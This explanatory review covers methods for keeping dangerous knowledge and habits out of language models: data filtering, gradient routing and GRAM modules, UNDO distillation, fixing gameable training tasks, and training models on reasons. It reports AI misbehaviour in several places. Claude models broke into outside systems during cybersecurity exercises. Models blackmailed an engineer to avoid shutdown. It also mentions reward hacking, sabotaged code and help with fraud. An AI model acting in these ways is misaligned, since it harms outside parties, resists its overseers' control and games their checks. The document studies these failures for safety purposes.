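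Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. The filtered models did well when a question came with a research abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave better protection overall than either alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

The researchers also trained models on false information about biological threats, which often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that biology-related text helped the models guess on multiple-choice questions, so the higher scores may not reflect real knowledge.

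A filter has to catch nearly all dangerous text, but dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers at Anthropic and Stanford, reports that removing individual tokens worked better than dropping whole documents. In one test, token filtering slowed a 1.8-billion-parameter model's learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power.

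### Keeping it where it can be deleted

Another approach is to let the model learn the dangerous material but control where in the network the knowledge is stored. *Gradient Routing*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, explains why this might work better than a penalty. Penalizing a model for showing an ability can give it an incentive to keep the ability but not show it when the penalty applies.

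Training uses a gradient to determine how to change each weight to improve the model's predictions. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small share of the weights for the dangerous topic and treat text in three ways.

- On text labeled dangerous, the model uses all its weights to make predictions, but the algorithm changes only the reserved ones.
- On text labeled safe, the algorithm switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
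- On unlabeled text, training proceeds as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. Once the model has begun to store a topic in the reserved weights, unlabeled text on that topic mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen just under 1 million tokens of it. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

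They also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and measured how much biology text it needed to match an unfiltered model.

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
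| Reserved weights, then deletion | 92 million |

The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). Relearning biology after deletion took about two-thirds of that amount, compared with about a tenth after RMU. Even the strictly filtered model needed less than 137 million tokens, presumably because it had already learned English and had picked up some biology from other articles.

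The method used about 5% more computing power to reach the same general ability. Its model was slightly weaker overall than the filtered ones, and a weaker model may relearn more slowly for that reason alone. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with an equally weak model that had been mildly filtered, the two relearned at the same pace. The method's small advantage over mild filtering in the table may therefore not be real, but its large advantage over RMU is. The Wikipedia model had only 254 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial model.

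In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the idea to several topics at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module of extra neurons for each topic to every layer of the network. In an 800-million-parameter model, they gave separate modules to virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering its topic out of the training data. It also resisted fine-tuning on the missing material about as well as filtering did, whereas an unlearning method applied after training did not.

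With four modules, a developer can assemble 16 versions of a model from one training run, whereas filtering would require 16 runs. GRAM also isolated topics better than filtering when half the data had no labels. A simpler alternative, which trains a filtered model and then adds a removable set of weights for each topic, did about as well in the main tests, but its performance dropped when all the added sets were active at once.

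The researchers tested models of up to 5 billion parameters. On the deleted topic, larger models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size, measured by how much training it would take to reach the same performance. But the larger models were still better at it than the smaller ones. Someone worried about misuse cares about absolute performance, so the trend is less reassuring than it first appears.

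Whether GRAM removes knowledge or only suppresses it depends on what the developer does with the module. If the developer deletes it before releasing the model, the released model is close to one that never learned the topic. If the developer keeps the module and switches it on for approved customers, the knowledge remains available, and safety depends on choosing those customers well and protecting the module from theft. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

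### Training a new model on the old one's answers

Filtering and reserved weights both have to be in place before training starts. A developer who discovers a dangerous skill afterwards can make the model stop showing it, but the model may still relearn it quickly. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, this happened even with a model whose answers matched those of a model that had never been taught the skill.

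In the same experiment, Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random starting weights to match the never-taught model. It then learned the skill about as slowly as the never-taught model did. This student and the earlier one had the same teacher and gave nearly the same answers, so the difference in how quickly they picked up the skill must have come from their starting weights.

In practice, a developer has no model that was never taught the skill, so Lee and colleagues next used an unlearned model as the teacher. The unlearned model still stores the skill, but its answers no longer show it, and a new student model learns only from those answers. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers did, in some tests almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. The quality of the teacher mattered. In arithmetic, where the aim was to forget multiplication and division,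 one unlearning method also damaged the model's addition and subtraction, and that model's student resisted relearning less well.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it. The student's starting weights are

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model is lost and β sets the strength of the noise. At α = 0 the student is the unlearned model itself, and if both are 1 it starts from scratch. The student then trains on the unlearned model's answers until it has recovered its useful abilities. Raising α makes the forgetting more durable and the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computing power. It also needed labels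 for only 0.01% of the data, while perfect filtering requires a judgment about every document.

Those results come from small models that the researchers trained themselves. On Gemma-2-2B, a model from Google, UNDO made dangerous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by about 5%, and some other methods had a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. Their explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take a longer, more expensive run.

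A student might also inherit habits the developer doesn't want. Anthropic has reported that training on well-behaved reasoning written by a misaligned model can make the student misaligned. As with the German-speaking models, habits can pass between closely related models through data that seem unrelated to those habits. An UNDO student is closely related to its teacher because it keeps part of the teacher's weights. Lee and colleagues tested skills and knowledge, such as Korean and multiplication, so it is uncertain whether the student would also lose a hidden habit.

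### Removing the incentive

Cleaner data can't fix a behavior that the training itself rewards. If cheating passes the check that decides the reward, reinforcement learning teaches cheating.

Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the automatic tests 10% of the time, while a cheat always passes. The developer adds a monitor that catches 80% of cheats and counts them as failures. Cheating now succeeds 20% of the time, still twice as often as honest work. The penalty has made cheating rarer, but because only undetected cheats earn a reward, it also favors cheats that are hard to detect. If the developer instead repairs the tests so that cheating never passes, only honest work earns a reward.

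This kind of repair drew attention in 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during four cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. OpenAI also had a security incident involving its agents, and Fortune (2026) reports that both companies cited their training environments as one source of the problem. In a later assessment, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehavior.

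The evidence that flawed rewards caused the incidents is weak. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic did not consider reward hacking a confirmed cause. The later assessment found no single cause of the models' biased reasoning, their tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue the task. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, as it likely would have if the tasks were directly rewarding it.

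Newer models behave better. In a simulated version of one exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models. Fixing the tasks may have contributed, but Anthropic also found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. To isolate the effect of the fixes, Anthropic would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in whether the tasks had been fixed.

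Repairing the tasks also takes a lot of work. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, presumably because more capable models find cheats that the task's writers never considered. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The pauses were meant to give Anthropic time to add monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, so they don't show how much work repairing the tasks alone would take.

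Even if developers fix every training task that can be gamed, the model won't have learned to turn down a chance to cheat. When a customer's task can be gamed, it may behave honestly, or it may discover that cheating works. To find out which, a developer would have to keep some training tasks in which cheating is possible but reliably caught.

### Teaching reasons

Some misbehavior comes from a gap in training. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this behavior in Claude 4 mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. When the model had tools and faced a dilemma itself, it apparently fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. Evidence for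 this is that the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Researchers tried several ways to fill the gap in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured misbehavior as an average across scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
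| The same kind of scenarios, in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the model thousands of examples of good behavior in situations like the test had surprisingly little effect. Examples that also explained why the model behaved that way worked much better. The most efficient examples showed the model advising a user who faced a dilemma, even though they resembled the test least because the model didn't face the dilemma itself.

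That difference from the test matters because training on test-like scenarios can make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received such training, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from the training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training.

Reasons may not be the whole explanation. Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behavior Anthropic intends. Without the rewriting, misbehavior was 19%. The unrevised drafts also gave advice about dilemmas and were written under an instruction to follow the constitution, so they presumably contained reasons too. Either the quality of the reasoning matters a great deal, or the rewriting added something besides reasons.

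Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a separate experiment, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was also meant to make the model harmless. The test used by He and colleagues, in which bad training resumes, would be harder to pass.

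The new training gives the model something else to fall back on but leaves the stories about dangerous AI in the training data, so it isn't strictly removal. In practice it may work as well as removal, provided it covers the situations the model will encounter.

So far these methods do not prevent every kind of failure. Anthropic has used them in every production model since Opus 4.5, including models that broke into outside systems during the cybersecurity exercises. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its tasks rewarded cheating. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes further failures, including sabotaged code and help with fraud, in models from several developers.

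### When bad data makes a better model

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that a model trained on some toxic text was easier to make polite afterwards, although filtering out such text seems an obvious choice. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, then tried several ways to reduce toxicity.

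One of these was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a "toxic" direction while it writes. The others were a prompt asking for respectful language, supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares a model trained only on clean text with one whose training data was 10% 4chan. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. The last two columns show each model's loss on ordinary text, where a higher loss means more damage to its general ability.

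| | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. The lowest toxicity score, 2.6, came with a large loss of general ability. Weak steering is the better comparison because it made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean one, with far less loss of general ability. With steering, the benefit of adding 4chan data peaked when it made up about 10% of the training data, then shrank as its share grew.

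Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. It has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so their directions overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other,

E = max |v · w|,

where v is the concept's direction, w is the direction of another concept, and both have length 1. If toxicity overlaps with medical vocabulary by 0.8, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units along the medical direction. With an overlap of 0.3, the side effect is only 3 units. In a tiny artificial network, a concept that was rare in the training data started out more entangled than the others, and became less so as the researchers added examples of it.

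The evidence for the larger models is less direct. Li and colleagues measured how accurately a simple classifier could detect toxicity from the models' internal activity. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in a model trained on 25% 4chan text, and the classifier did especially well on more parts of that network. This shows that the concept of toxicity was easier to find, but not how much it overlapped with other concepts.

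Under strong steering, a set of 200 adversarial prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. With so few prompts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Filtering out the 4chan text made toxicity harder to suppress with steering than leaving it in would have. This fits the definition of entrenchment, though the filtered model was less toxic before any correction. The benefit of keeping the 4chan text also depends on the correction staying in place, because anyone who can download the weights can switch the steering off and get the more toxic model. Li and colleagues did not test whether any of the corrections survive further training.

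The result seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that facts and tendencies respond differently to filtering. A fact about modifying a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that hasn't read them can't easily produce it. Toxicity requires no special knowledge, and Li and colleagues' clean model still scored 41.4, perhaps because ordinary text contains all the words needed for an insult. When O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, they found that filtering harmful content from the training data didn't consistently make the models more resistant to fine-tuning.

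If O'Brien and colleagues are right, developers should filter out dangerous technical knowledge but be more careful about removing examples of bad conduct, which may help a model recognize what to avoid. They present this as speculation, and it rests on comparing models that differ in many other ways. To test it directly, researchers could remove dangerous facts from one copy of a dataset and toxic language from another, then give the resulting models the same corrections and attacks.

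### Where removal is out of reach

Taking out dual-use knowledge removes its good uses along with the bad ones, and sometimes related knowledge too. Strict filtering in the Wikipedia experiment removed articles on medicine and chemistry to get rid of the biology in them. Modules reduce this loss when a topic has clear boundaries. But Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

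Removal also fails to last if the model can pick the behavior up again from its surroundings. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a dangerous abstract once somebody supplied it, and a model with a search tool could find one by itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the search tool directly, so the model might add little. It could still help by explaining a paper that the person can't follow. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a question posted in a forum discussion of the method, raises the possibility that future models will keep learning after release and work out the missing knowledge for themselves. Habits could return in the same way. A model trained on repaired tasks may learn to cheat if it goes on learning from customers' tasks that reward cheating.

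Finally, the model may already be in use. Filtering and modules require a new training run, and even UNDO needs more than half as much computing power as a new run to reach its full durability. Developers often train a smaller model on a larger one's answers anyway, because the smaller model is cheaper to run, and Lee and colleagues point out that unlearning the dangerous skill first would take little extra computing power. That helps with the next model, but until it is ready, the developer has to rely on refusals and classifiers for the current one. If the current model's weights are public, nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.
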